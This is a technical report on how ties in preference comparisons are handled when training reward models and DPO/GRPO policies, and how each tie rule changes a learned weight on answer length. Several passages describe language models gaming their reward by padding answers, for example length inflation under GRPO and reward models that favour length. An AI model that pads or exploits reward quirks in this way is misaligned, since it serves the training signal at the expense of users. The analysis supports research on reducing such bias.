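# Ties in preference data and reward models, and the pull of length and other incidental features

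## Comparisons, ties and reward models

Preference data record comparisons between answers to the same prompt. A person, or an AI model acting as a judge, reads two answers and marks the better one. Developers collect thousands of these marks and use them to train a language model to produce the kind of answer judged better. This family of methods is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Comparisons are popular because they are easier to make than absolute grades. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) gives the example of a rater who cannot tell whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but can confidently pick the more accurate of two.

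However, some pairs don't have a better answer. For example, suppose a rater compares two replies to the prompt "Why does bread dough rise?" The short one explains in forty words that yeast feeds on sugars in the flour and gives off carbon dioxide, which the gluten traps. The long one makes the same points in a hundred and fifty words, with an opening that restates the question, a bulleted list and a closing summary. The rater has to mark the more correct explanation, but both are correct and neither leaves anything out.

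The primary label is the judgement a comparison is meant to record, in this case correctness. A pair is strict if one reply wins on the primary label, and a tie if neither does. Length and bullet points are incidental features here, meaning properties the label doesn't measure (many papers call them "spurious features"). These classifications depend on the task. If the rater had been looking for the more concise answer, length would have been part of the primary label and the short reply would have won. A rater need not be indifferent between replies that tie on correctness, and may much prefer reading the short one.

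### From a judgement to a trained model

Suppose for a moment that the long reply had named the wrong gas. The pair is then strict, the short reply wins, and the training method needs a way to turn that win into numbers. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a score $s$ and sets the probability that answer A beats answer B to

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(s_A - s_B), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

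The difference $m = s_A - s_B$ is the margin. A margin of 0 gives each answer an even chance of being preferred, a margin of 1 gives A a 73% chance, and a margin of 3 gives it 95%. These probabilities depend only on the margin, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change them. A score therefore ranks an answer against others for the same prompt but does not measure its absolute quality.

Training fits the scores by minimising the loss $-\log \sigma(m)$ over all pairs, where $m$ is now the winner's score minus the loser's. The loss is about 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.05 when the winner leads by 3, and 3.05 when it trails by 3. The size of the loss's slope, $1 - \sigma(m)$, determines how strongly each pair affects the model. It is close to 1 when the winner trails by a wide margin, 0.5 when the scores are equal, and about 0.05 when the winner leads by 3.

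The formula assigns no probability to a tie. The probabilities that A wins and that B wins add up to one, so when the scores are equal, the model predicts that a rater will choose each answer half the time and never call them equal. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, consider it a weakness that the model always gives the higher-scoring answer better odds, however small the gap.

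A reward model is the most direct use of the formula. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a score instead of the next word. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the reward model behind InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. Labelers ranked between four and nine answers per prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs, and the reward model learned from those pairs with the loss above. The language model then wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) raised the probability of high-scoring ones. A penalty limited how far the language model drifted from its starting point. The labelers' judgements therefore reach the language model only through the scores, which also pass on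 any tendency the reward model learned from the pairs.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the objective that RLHF already uses, high reward minus a penalty for drift, and worked out which reward a given language model would be optimal for. Up to a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt, that reward is

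$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$ for prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same quantity for the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the price of drift. In a comparison the shared term cancels, so DPO can put this quantity straight into the Bradley–Terry loss as the score. If training has doubled the probability of the short bread answer and left the long one alone, the margin is $\beta \log 2$, or about 0.07 with $\beta$ at 0.1. Each update makes the winner more likely and the loser less likely, and the update is larger when the current order is wrong. The method needs to know which answer is which. A tie gives it no winner to raise.

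Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) works from scores, not from stored pairs. As *DeepSeekMath* (2024) sets out the method, the language model writes a group of answers to one prompt (64 in that project), a reward model scores each, and the score is compared with the group's own average:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Answers above the average become more likely and answers below it less likely. If four answers earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average and standard deviation are both 0.5, and the advantages $\hat{A}_i$ are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The reward can also come from a rule, such as a check of the final answer to a sum. A group is tied when every answer has the same primary reward. Each reward then equals the average, so the primary reward favours none of the answers.

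### Where ties come from

Some prompts have several equally good answers. A request for a prime number between 10 and 20 has four correct answers, and judging them more carefully would not show that 13 is better than 17. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test suite for reward models, has a "Ties" subset of such prompts. A reward model does well on it if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one, and if the gap between correct and incorrect answers is wider than the spread among the correct ones. The second condition matters for training because a reward model that scores 13 far above 17 trains the language model to prefer 13, even though neither answer is better.

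Other ties come from a scale too coarse to separate the answers. If a judge can only pass or fail the bread replies, both pass, and both would still pass if one also explained why dough rises faster in a warm kitchen. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three AI judges score 15,406 candidate answers from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, in five formats. With a pass-or-fail verdict, two or more answers shared the top score in 77–78% of prompts. A 0–100 scale carried only as much information as a scale with 7 to 12 evenly used levels.

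*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports a similar result for a single judge that gave only about 20 distinct scores. It tied 67% of pairs, and with four candidates per prompt, two or more almost always shared the best score. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), the ratings cluster near the top of the scale, so that even rejected answers average between 7 and 8 out of 10 with some judges. On a 1–5 scale, one judge (InternLM2.5 20B) rated the chosen answer strictly above the rejected one in only 16.9% of pairs. Human raters have a similar limit. The statisticians Rao and Kupper, whose 1967 model Chen and colleagues build on, assumed that a judge declares a tie whenever the difference is too small to perceive.

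The remaining source of ties is disagreement. If one rater finds the bulleted list in the long bread reply helpful and another finds it padding, the vote is tied at one each. Such disagreement is common. Ouyang and colleagues screened and trained their labelers, who still agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes such splits to the fact that preference labels are judgements made under instructions, time pressure and possible ambiguity, so two reasonable people can differ. An AI judge can also give inconsistent verdicts on the same pair, picking whichever reply it is shown first. A pipeline that runs both orders may record a tie when the verdicts conflict.

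Gondara and colleagues found position bias in both of the comparative formats they tried, and the favoured position varied from judge to judge. This bias makes direct comparison a less attractive remedy for coarse scales. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good* reports an experiment in which a version of GPT-5 directly compared the two answers in each of 7,000 pairs. It could answer "tie" but almost never did. The direct comparisons also led to better choices between two answers than the scores did, so many of the differences the scores had hidden were real. But a judge that nearly always names a winner will also name one for 13 against 17, where the choice can only reflect position, length or some other incidental feature.

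Ties look alike in a finished dataset, but what a developer can do about one depends on its source. If a coarse scale hid a difference between two answers, finer measurement can find the better one, but it cannot find a winner when the answers are equal. If a tie comes from disagreement, the disagreement may be noise that more votes would average out, or it may be a lasting difference in what people value. In the latter case, Zhao warns, averaging erases the structure that one would want to keep.

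### Five rules for a tie

A tied pair has to go somewhere. Five rules cover nearly everything that developers and researchers do with one:

- Discard: drop the pair, so that the model never trains on it.
- Forced choice: make the rater name a winner even when the answers seem equal.
- Balanced label: enter the tie as half a win for each answer, either by listing the pair in both orders or by drawing the winner at random.
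- Tie as its own outcome: replace Bradley–Terry with a model that gives a probability to a draw as well as to each win.
- Second criterion: apply a further test, such as brevity or the verdict of another judge, only when the primary label ties.

Discarding ties is common with DPO because its loss requires a winner. Chen and colleagues object that this wastes expensive judgements, and they instead use the models of Rao and Kupper and of Davidson (1970), which allow for ties. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) takes the same approach for reward models, and *TODO* (2024), whose subtitle includes the phrase "ternary preferences", does so for preference optimization.

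Forced choice is harder to spot, because it often happens before there is a dataset to inspect. A rater whose screen has no "equal" button has to pick a winner, and the result looks like any other strict preference. This leaves researchers with little data on ties. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* lists the lack of human-annotated datasets with ties as a limitation of its experiments. An automatic metric can also force a choice. When Chen and colleagues needed near-equal translations, they picked the two with the closest quality scores, and the one with the slightly higher score became the nominal winner.

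The rules all apply when the primary label favors neither reply. If a rule still produces a winner for the bread pair, the model has to fit that result using some difference between the two replies, and the visible differences are 110 words of length and some bullet points.

### Why length is the usual test case

Any incidental feature could fill that gap, but researchers study length far more than the others, partly because it is easy to measure. Counting words takes no judgement, whereas measuring a confident or flattering tone requires a separate rater.

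Length also tends to accompany quality, so raters often have good reason to choose longer answers. Zhao describes a case in which annotators prefer detailed answers because the terse ones lack important qualifications. The reward model learns length as a useful predictor, and the language model then produces needlessly long answers that score well but help less. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects earlier findings that longer answers are over-represented among the chosen ones in preference datasets, and that reward models have correlated with length, independently of content quality, since RLHF was first applied to language models. The length weight measures how much a model's score rises with length when quality is held fixed.

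Finally, a language model can add length without improving the answer. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) demonstrates this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Under standard GRPO, the model's average answer on Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of difficult chat prompts, grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). With a method that rescales the reward to discourage padding, the average stayed at 1,178 tokens while the benchmark score rose from 77.2 to 92.8. An AI judge produces that score, so it is not a pure measure of quality. But seven extra tokens cannot explain a gain of fifteen points, so most of the growth under standard GRPO was unnecessary.

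Checking a reward model for length bias before reinforcement learning may not be enough. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a technical report on a reasoning model, describes how offline tests and preventive fixes often failed to stop the bias from appearing once reinforcement learning began. So the developers watched for it during training and recalibrated the reward model whenever the language model started to gain reward by writing more.

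Length is only one of several incidental features. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that reward models rely on a number of these features, which are correlated, and that correcting for one can shift the pressure to the others. A tie rule that keeps answers short might therefore lead the model to favor headings or bold type, which a test that counts only words would miss.

Two questions remain about the bread pair and the many like it. Does length come to dominate what the model learns when a large share of comparisons tie on the primary label? Which of the five rules prevent that?

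## What theory says each tie rule does to the weight on length

A real reward model draws on a great many features of an answer, but two are enough to show what a tie does. Take a model that scores each answer by

$$s = w_q \times \text{quality} + w_\ell \times \text{length}.$$

The margin of answer A over answer B is $m = w_q\,q + w_\ell\,\ell$, where $q$ is A's lead in quality, $\ell$ is its lead in length, and $w_\ell$ is the length weight. The two bread replies are equally correct, so $q = 0$ and, if we set aside the bullet points for now, the margin between them is $w_\ell\,\ell$.

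### How a tied pair moves the weights

Under a balanced label, the Bradley–Terry loss for the pair becomes

$$L_{\text{tie}}(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[-\log\sigma(m) - \log\sigma(-m)\right],$$

and its slope with respect to the margin is $\sigma(m) - \tfrac{1}{2}$. The slope for each weight is that number times the pair's difference in the feature:

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{tie}}}{\partial w_q} = \left(\sigma(m)-\tfrac{1}{2}\right) q = 0, \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{tie}}}{\partial w_\ell} = \left(\sigma(m)-\tfrac{1}{2}\right) \ell.$$

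The two replies have the same quality, so quality cancels out of the margin. Length does not cancel, and the gradient on $w_\ell$ is zero only when the margin is zero. Training lowers $w_\ell$ when the model scores the longer reply higher and raises it when the model scores the shorter reply higher. The same algebra holds for DPO.

When a tie counts as half a win for each reply, the two halves cancel only if the model's margin between the replies is zero. At any other margin, the half that pushes the margin back toward zero is stronger. Suppose the model scores the long reply 1 point higher, giving it a 73% chance of winning. A win for the long reply pushes the margin up with a force of 0.27, and a win for the short reply pushes it down with a force of 0.73, so the average is a downward push of 0.23. Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026), in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize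 better*, trace this to the convexity of the loss, whose slope gets steeper the more wrong the model is. They call adding ties with balanced labels to a dataset "tie training".

If raters are forced to choose and pick the longer reply in a share $p$ of ties, the slope becomes $\sigma(m) - p$, and the pull stops once the model gives the longer reply a probability of $p$. With $p$ at 75%, that happens at a margin of 1.10. If raters always pick the longer reply, the loss on ties keeps falling as $w_\ell$ grows, and only the other pairs in the dataset limit that growth. If they always pick the shorter reply, the loss on ties keeps falling as $w_\ell$ decreases.

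A discarded pair contributes no gradient, so it leaves the length weight where the strict pairs set it. The DPO variants of Chen and colleagues treat a tie as a separate outcome that is most probable at a margin of zero, so training on a tie pulls the margin toward zero, as a balanced label does.

### An example with 1,000 pairs

How much these effects matter depends on the rest of the data. We calculated the figures below for this report using an exact logistic regression on an invented dataset, and checked each solution by substituting it back into the equations.

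The dataset has 1,000 pairs. In 600 of them, the better answer is also longer and wins 90% of the time. In another 200, the better answer is shorter and wins 70% of the time. The remaining 200 are ties. The better answer has a quality lead of 1, and the length difference is +1 or −1.

Without the ties, the solution takes two lines. The sum $w_q + w_\ell$ has to match the log-odds of a 90% win rate, which is 2.20, and the difference $w_q - w_\ell$ has to match the log-odds of 70%, which is 0.85. Half the sum gives a quality weight of 1.52, and half the difference gives a length weight of 0.67. With the ties included, the equations need a numerical solution:

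| What happens to the 200 ties | Length weight | Quality weight | Chance the model gives the longer of two equally good answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discarded | 0.67 | 1.52 | 66% |
| Balanced label | 0.44 | 1.57 | 61% |
| Longer answer wins 75% | 0.80 | 1.51 | 69% |
| Longer answer always wins | 1.20 | 1.53 | 77% |
| Shorter answer always wins | −0.34 | 1.94 | 41% |

Balanced labels cut the length weight by about a third, but not to zero, because the 800 strict pairs still push it up. With 800 balanced ties instead of 200, the length weight would be 0.21. As the number of ties grows without limit, the length weight approaches zero and the quality weight approaches 1.73, the value it would have if length were not an input to the model.

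Drawing each tie's winner at random has the same average effect as listing the pair in both orders, but it adds noise. With 200 ties, the length weight would typically vary by about 0.05 from one draw to the next.

Forced choices do worse than balanced labels when raters pick the longer answer more than half the time. They do worse than discarding the ties only when raters pick it more than 66% of the time, or in more than about 133 of the 200 ties. The model trained without ties already gives the longer of two equal answers a 66% chance, so forced choices that favor the longer answer at that rate don't change the fit. This break-even rate depends on the dataset, and would be 50% if the strict pairs gave length no weight.

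Giving every tie to the shorter answer makes the length weight negative, so the model scores answers lower for being long. For the weight to be zero, the shorter answer would have to win 80% of the ties, and nobody would know that figure in advance. Thornley and colleagues make a similar objection to training on pairs picked so that the better answer scores lower on some incidental feature. The effect of such pairs on the weight has no natural stopping point, whereas the effect of balanced ties stops when the weight reaches zero.

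### Why strict pairs give length any weight

The example takes its win rates as given. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, ask where a length weight comes from. They divide the features of an answer into causal ones, which determine how good it is, and spurious ones, which don't. These correspond to quality and incidental features here. They assume that an answer's score is a weighted sum of its features, as in the two-feature model above. DPO and training a linear reward model then both amount to logistic regression on the feature differences between winner and loser.

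Logistic regression has no general closed-form solution, so they assume small margins and replace the curve $\sigma(z)$ with the straight line $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{z}{4}$. Training then settles where

$$\Sigma\,\theta = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu.$$

Here $\theta$ lists how far each weight has moved from the starting model. The vector $\mu$ holds the average difference between winner and loser on each feature, and the matrix $\Sigma$ holds the average products of those differences. With one quality feature and one length feature, solving for the length weight gives

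$$\theta_\ell = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\mu_\ell - \dfrac{\Sigma_{q\ell}}{\Sigma_{qq}}\,\mu_q}{\Sigma_{\ell\ell} - \dfrac{\Sigma_{q\ell}^2}{\Sigma_{qq}}}.$$

The denominator is positive unless length and quality are perfectly correlated, so the numerator determines the sign. The numerator contains the two sources of incidental weight that Moya and colleagues identify, although their general formula groups the terms differently. The first, mean bias, is $\mu_\ell$, the amount by which winners are longer than losers. The second, leakage, arises because length and quality vary together.

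Their main theorem states that if either $\mu_\ell$ or $\Sigma_{q\ell}$ differs from zero, the length weight is "generically" nonzero.

The numerator measures how much longer the winners are than their lead in quality would predict. The leakage term is subtracted, so it lowers the length weight when better answers tend to be longer, even though the word "leakage" suggests that credit due to quality spills over onto length. If longer answers are usually better and yet winners aren't any longer than losers, raters must have been marking length down, and the fitted weight is negative.

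In the 1,000-pair example with the ties discarded, winners lead by 0.7 on quality and 0.5 on length, $\Sigma_{q\ell}$ is 0.5, and the other two entries of $\Sigma$ are 1. With $\beta$ at 1, the formula gives a weight on length of $2(0.5 - 0.35)/0.75 = 0.40$, compared with the exact answer of 0.67. The formula gets the direction right, but its estimate is much too low because margins in the example reach 2.2. Moya and colleagues put the error of the straight-line approximation below 0.02 for margins up to 1 and below 0.12 for margins up to 2.

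### Why more data of the same kind does not help

Ten thousand pairs in the same proportions would give the same length weight of 0.67 as one thousand, so a weight produced in this way isn't due to sampling error.

Moya and colleagues use this to bound how badly a trained model does in use. They split the shortfall into an estimation error and a shift error. The estimation error comes from the finite sample and shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so four times the data halves it. The shift error is the gap between the best weights for the training data and the best weights for the situation where the model is used, and more training pairs don't change it.

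The length weight does damage only if the relation between length and quality changes. To first order, the change in the training objective is

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\theta_\ell\left(\mu_\ell^{\text{use}} - \mu_\ell^{\text{train}}\right),$$

provided the quality differences stay the same. If longer answers keep winning by as much as they did in training, the expression is zero and the length weight is harmless by this measure. It becomes harmful when the correlation weakens or reverses. That is a real possibility for length, because the training pairs may seldom have contained the kind of padding that reinforcement learning can produce.

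### How far balanced ties shrink the weight

Let $\alpha$ be the share of strict pairs in the mixture and $1-\alpha$ the share of ties with balanced labels. Let $v_S$ be the average squared length difference in the strict pairs and $v_T$ the same quantity in the ties. Moya and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, the new length weight divided by the old one is at most

$$\frac{\alpha\,v_S}{\alpha\,v_S + (1-\alpha)\,v_T}.$$

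If 20% of pairs are ties and length differences are the same size in ties and non-ties, the ratio is 0.8. If the squared length differences are five times as large in the ties, it falls to 0.44. Ties that differ a lot in length lower the ratio more than ties that barely differ.

In the 1,000-pair example, the formula guarantees that ties cut the weight on length by at least 20%, and the exact regression gave a cut of 34%. Part of the difference comes from the correlation between length and quality. In the exact solution for two features, ties leave the numerator of $\theta_\ell$ unchanged and add $\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}v_T$ to the denominator. Without ties, that denominator is smaller than $v_S$, so adding this term has a larger effect than adding it to $v_S$ would.

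The theorem needs a "stability" assumption, which excludes cases where adding ties would increase the force that drives the incidental weight. The direct solution shows that this assumption always holds in the small-margin model when length is the only incidental feature, because adding ties doesn't change the numerator and can only increase the denominator.

When there are several incidental features, ties that reduce the weight on one can increase the weight on another. Suppose that, after controlling for quality, length and bullet points have a correlation of 0.5 in the strict pairs, and that these pairs give length a weight of 1 and bullets a weight of 0. Now add ties that differ in length but never in bullets. By the same equations, enough ties to halve the weight on length will raise the weight on bullets from 0 to 0.25, because bullets can partly stand in for length. *Reward Bias Substitution*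 warned of this kind of shift between correlated features.

The bread pair has the opposite defect. Its long reply has both the extra words and the bullets, so a balanced label constrains only the sum of the two effects. A positive weight on length and an equal negative weight on bullets would satisfy it. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, ties suppress incidental weights only along the directions in which the ties vary. A varied set of ties avoids this problem, even for features nobody has thought to measure, which Thornley and colleagues count as one of the method's main attractions.

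### When labels depend on quality alone

Despite the theorem, a correlation between length and quality can leave length with no weight. This matters because good answers are often longer. The theorem holds only "generically", which a footnote to the proof defines as outside a set of problem instances with measure zero. The proof lets $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ vary independently, but in a labelled dataset the raters' choices produce $\mu$ from the same pairs that determine $\Sigma$, and one very natural kind of rater produces exactly such an exception.

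Take a pair in random order, and let answer A win with probability $\sigma(tq)$. This is a Bradley–Terry rater who responds to quality alone, with $t$ setting how sharply. To fill in the formula, turn every difference around so that it runs from winner to loser. Products such as $q\ell$ stay the same when both signs flip, so $\Sigma_{qq} = E[q^2]$ and $\Sigma_{q\ell} = E[q\ell]$, where $E$ is the average over pairs. The plain averages do depend on who wins. For small margins $2\sigma(tq) - 1 \approx tq/2$, which gives

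$$\mu_q = E\big[(2\sigma(tq)-1)\,q\big] \approx \tfrac{t}{2}\,E[q^2], \qquad \mu_\ell = E\big[(2\sigma(tq)-1)\,\ell\big] \approx \tfrac{t}{2}\,E[q\ell].$$

Put these into the numerator of the length weight:

$$\mu_\ell - \frac{\Sigma_{q\ell}}{\Sigma_{qq}}\,\mu_q \;\approx\; \tfrac{t}{2}\,E[q\ell] - \frac{E[q\ell]}{E[q^2]}\cdot\tfrac{t}{2}\,E[q^2] = 0.$$

Mean bias and leakage cancel to first order. Winners are longer than losers, but only by as much as their better quality explains. The remainder is of order $t^3$, and it also vanishes if the average length lead is proportional to the quality lead, as it is for normally distributed features. An exact logistic regression doesn't need that condition. With unlimited data, its loss is lowest at the true win probabilities, where the length weight is zero.

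The 1,000-pair example shows this if we change it so that the better answer wins 90% of the time whether it is longer or shorter. The longer answer still wins 560 of the 800 strict pairs, or 70%, so length predicts winning quite well. But $w_q + w_\ell$ and $w_q - w_\ell$ now have to match the same log-odds, so the length weight is zero.

A correlation between length and quality isn't enough to make a model favor length. Forced choices would also do no harm if the rater picked the longer of two equally good answers half the time, because those choices would amount to a balanced label.

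### What breaks the cancellation

Raters who like length are the clearest exception. If answer A wins with probability $\sigma(tq + h\ell)$, the same derivation gives a length weight of about $h/\beta$, so the model learns the raters' own taste for length. The main theory excludes such raters by assuming that changing incidental features would not change preferences. The paper's appendix on its linear experiments is less consistent, because it describes labels that depend on the full difference between the answers, including incidental features.

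One set of runs in that appendix compares three ways of generating data, and it is useful for seeing where the incidental weight comes from:

- In one version there is no rater. The differences come from a normal distribution with an arbitrary mean and covariance, so nothing ties $\mu$ to $\Sigma$.
- In another, quality and incidental features are independent, and the simulated rater responds to both.
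- Only the remaining version has a rater who responds to quality alone while the incidental features correlate with quality.

In that last version, the incidental weights overshot, then drifted downward over 15,000 training steps. Moya and colleagues think the final weights differed from their formula because the margins had grown too large for the approximation. Another possible reason, based on the cancellation argument, is that the weights were still falling toward zero when training ended. Margins stayed below 1 throughout only in the version without a rater, so the small-margin assumption failed in both versions with one.

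The overshoot suggests another exception: stopping training early. At the start of training the weights move in the direction of $\mu$, and winners are longer, so the length weight rises at first even with perfectly clean raters. Length becomes redundant only as the quality weight catches up. In the 90%-either-way version of the example, under the small-margin equations, the length weight climbs to 0.31 when the quality weight is 0.98 and then falls back to zero, so a run stopped at that peak would keep a length weight of 0.31.

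Capping the size of the weights can have a similar effect, because once the quality weight can't grow any further, putting a little weight on length improves the fit. The paper's experiments on deployment error generate labels from quality alone but restrict the weights to a ball of radius 1.

The exception that seems hardest to avoid with real language models is noise in the model's measure of quality. A model can count words almost perfectly, but it has to infer correctness from imperfect signs. Suppose quality and length each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and the model's measure of quality has added noise of variance 0.25. Raters respond to true quality alone. The small-margin solution is then $0.75t$ for the noisy quality measure and $0.125t$ for length. Length gets a sixth of the weight that quality gets because it carries information about quality that the noisy measure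 has lost. The paper's neural-network experiments have this structure, with a noise scale of 1.0 on the quality features and 0.15 on one incidental "shortcut" feature.

In the original 1,000-pair example, length may also stand in for the size of the quality gap, which is lost when quality is coded only as better or worse. The better answer wins 90% of the time when it is longer and 70% when it is shorter. This could be because raters like length, or because the quality gap is wider in the pairs where the better answer is longer. The length weight is 0.67 in both cases. If raters like length, they will lean toward the longer answer when forced to choose in a tie, but if they don't, they will split evenly and their forced choices will lower the weight on length.

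Error-free labels can also break the cancellation. Under Bradley–Terry, a small gap in quality gives a nearly even split of wins and a large gap gives a lopsided one, but a rater who never errs always picks the better answer, however small the gap. Suppose the better answer is always one unit longer, and its quality lead is 1 in half the pairs and 3 in the rest. With error-free labels, winners lead on average by 2 on quality and 1 on length, so the numerator is $1 - \tfrac{2}{5}\times 2 = 0.2$.

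Thornley and colleagues claim that incidental weights appear even when no label points the wrong way. They are right in this case, although the formula still gives zero if the average length lead is proportional to the quality lead. In an exact regression, perfect labels make the quality weight grow without limit, so the small-margin formula describes only the early part of training.

Finally, the data may never separate length from quality. One of the paper's reward-model experiments compares items in which a quality feature and the incidental feature always change together. No amount of such data can show which feature the raters cared about, and ordinary gradient descent starting from zero splits the weight equally between them. The theorem does not cover this case, because it requires a matrix $\Sigma$ that rules out perfect correlation. The paper's hotel-recommendation test for a language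 model comes close to it, with a correlation of 0.99.

All this narrows the theorem, but the theorem is still useful. Length gets weight because of identifiable faults in the labels, the features or the training run, and real pipelines probably have several of these faults at once. The result on data quantity also needs qualifying. More pairs won't fix the problem if raters prefer longer responses or the model can't measure quality accurately. But where the cancellation holds, the length weight left in a small sample is only noise, and more data will remove it.

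### Near-ties

Real datasets contain few exact ties and many close pairs. A developer could study each close pair, work out which answer is better and train on that instead of balancing the labels. Thornley and colleagues call this slight-preference training and argue that it matches balanced labels only as the difference in quality approaches zero.

Balanced labels take weight off length because they guarantee that the longer answer loses half the time. True labels don't guarantee this when longer answers tend to be better, because even a slightly better answer is then the longer one a little more than half the time. Suppose the differences in quality and length between two answers are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5. At a quality gap of one standard deviation, the better answer is longer in 72% of pairs. At a tenth of a standard deviation the figure is 52%, and it reaches 50% only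 when the gap is zero. A reward model with a perfect measure of quality could fit this pattern using quality alone, but one with a noisy measure will put some weight on length.

True labels have the advantage of also training the model on quality. But the pull on the quality weight is proportional to the quality gap, so it vanishes in the same limit. When the gap is small enough for slight preferences to work as well as balanced ties against length, this advantage is gone, and someone still has to find the winner in each pair.

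Balanced labels on near-ties have a drawback, because they treat a small real difference as no difference. In the equations of Moya and colleagues, this adds $\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\tau^2$ to the quality entry of $\Sigma$, where $\tau^2$ is the average squared quality difference in the near-ties. With 30% near-ties and a $\tau^2$ of 0.1, a value they tried, this adds 0.04 to the entry of 1 for the strict pairs. The quality weight would fall by about 4%, which seems small as long as the pairs really are close.

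The larger danger comes from the judge, whose preference for length has the most influence when two answers are nearly equal. Thornley and colleagues warn that labels from such pairs can raise the weight on length instead of lowering it as intended. For example, if a judge gives longer answers one extra point of margin, it will pick a shorter answer that is better by three points 88% of the time, but one that is better by only 0.2 points 31% of the time.

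Such labels raise the length weight if the judge picks the longer answer more often than the break-even rate from earlier. This judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 73% of the time. The break-even rate in the 1,000-pair example is 66%, so training on the verdicts would do more harm than dropping the pairs. If the same judge had labelled the whole dataset, and the model could measure quality accurately, the strict pairs would already have given length a weight of 1 and the close pairs would leave it there. Balanced labels would lower the weight in both situations, provided the answers really are equal. A judge that favours length will also call some pairs equal when the shorter answer is better, and balanced labels on those pairs keep the length weight above zero.

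## What published datasets and training reports do with ties

Researchers were already using balanced labels in 2017, on simulated robots and Atari games. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed raters pairs of video clips one to two seconds long. A rater could prefer either clip, call them equally good, or say that they were impossible to compare. Each verdict became two weights, $\mu(1)$ and $\mu(2)$, and the reward model minimised

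$$-\mu(1)\log P(1 \succ 2) - \mu(2)\log P(2 \succ 1).$$

If a rater preferred one clip, that clip got a weight of 1 and the other got 0. If the rater called them "equally good", each got a half, which makes this the balanced-label loss from the previous section. The dataset excluded pairs that the rater could not compare. A single "tie" button would have merged "equally good" with "can't compare", although only "equally good" is evidence that the margin should be zero.

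In some runs, a program with access to the true game score replaced the rater. Points are rare in some Atari games, so both clips often earned nothing and the program reported indifference. Christiano and colleagues thought such ties were still very informative for the reward model, as long as they were not too common. They also assumed that human raters answer at random 10% of the time, which keeps the predicted chance of any verdict between 5% and 95%. This limits the effect of careless errors on easy pairs but barely changes predictions for near-ties, which are already close to 50%.

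In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) applied the same rule to a version of GPT-3 that answers questions using a web browser. Raters compared about 21,500 pairs of answers and judged whether one was better overall or the two were equally good. The reward model treated each tie as a 50% label. The raters also made more detailed annotations, but the reward model was trained only on the overall rating, so "equally good" could mean that one answer was more accurate and the other better organised.

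### Forced choices and strength ratings

The reward-model loss that Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT has a winner and a loser in every term. If a labeler ranked two answers equal, that pair would have to be dropped or split before training. The labelers also graded overall quality from 1 to 7. At least two of any nine answers must share a grade on that scale, but a strict ranking would still place one above the other.

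*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of open models, describes a forced choice. Annotators wrote a prompt, picked one of two responses, and then rated their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better / unsure", so they had to pick a winner even when unsure. Meta collected more than a million comparisons this way and turned them into chosen and rejected responses.

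The strength ratings entered the loss as an offset $m(r)$, which was larger for stronger preferences:

$$-\log\sigma\big(m - m(r)\big).$$

Here $m$ is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. When the two scores are equal, the gradient of the loss with respect to $m$ has magnitude 0.5 with no offset, as it would for any strict pair, and 0.73 with an offset of 1. A balanced label would give a gradient of zero, so using a small offset for a weak preference reduces the gradient but does not turn the preference into a tie.

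Meta's reward models did little better than chance on pairs that annotators marked "negligibly better / unsure", with accuracy between 52% and 55% across two reward models and two test sets. On "significantly better" pairs, the safety model reached 94% on the safety test set and the helpfulness model reached 81% on the helpfulness test set. If annotators had strongly favoured longer responses when unsure, and the reward models had learned that preference, accuracy on the unsure pairs should have been higher. A slight preference for length could still have gone unnoticed.

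The accuracy figures also give a lower limit on how common these weak choices were. On the safety test set, the safety model was right on 55.3% of pairs with the lowest rating, 65.7% of "slightly better" pairs, and a higher share of pairs in the two stronger grades. Its overall accuracy was 64.5%, so at least about 11% of the pairs must have had the lowest rating. The true share could be much higher.

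Meta's safety data contain a second kind of tie. Annotators also labelled each response as safe or unsafe, and Meta excluded pairs in which the annotator preferred an unsafe response to a safe one. In 18% of the remaining pairs, the preferred response was safe and the other was not. Both responses were safe in 47% and both were unsafe in 35%, so 82% of the pairs were tied on the safety label. In those pairs, the annotator's preference decided the winner. This is close to the second-criterion rule, with safety as the first criterion and general preference as the second.

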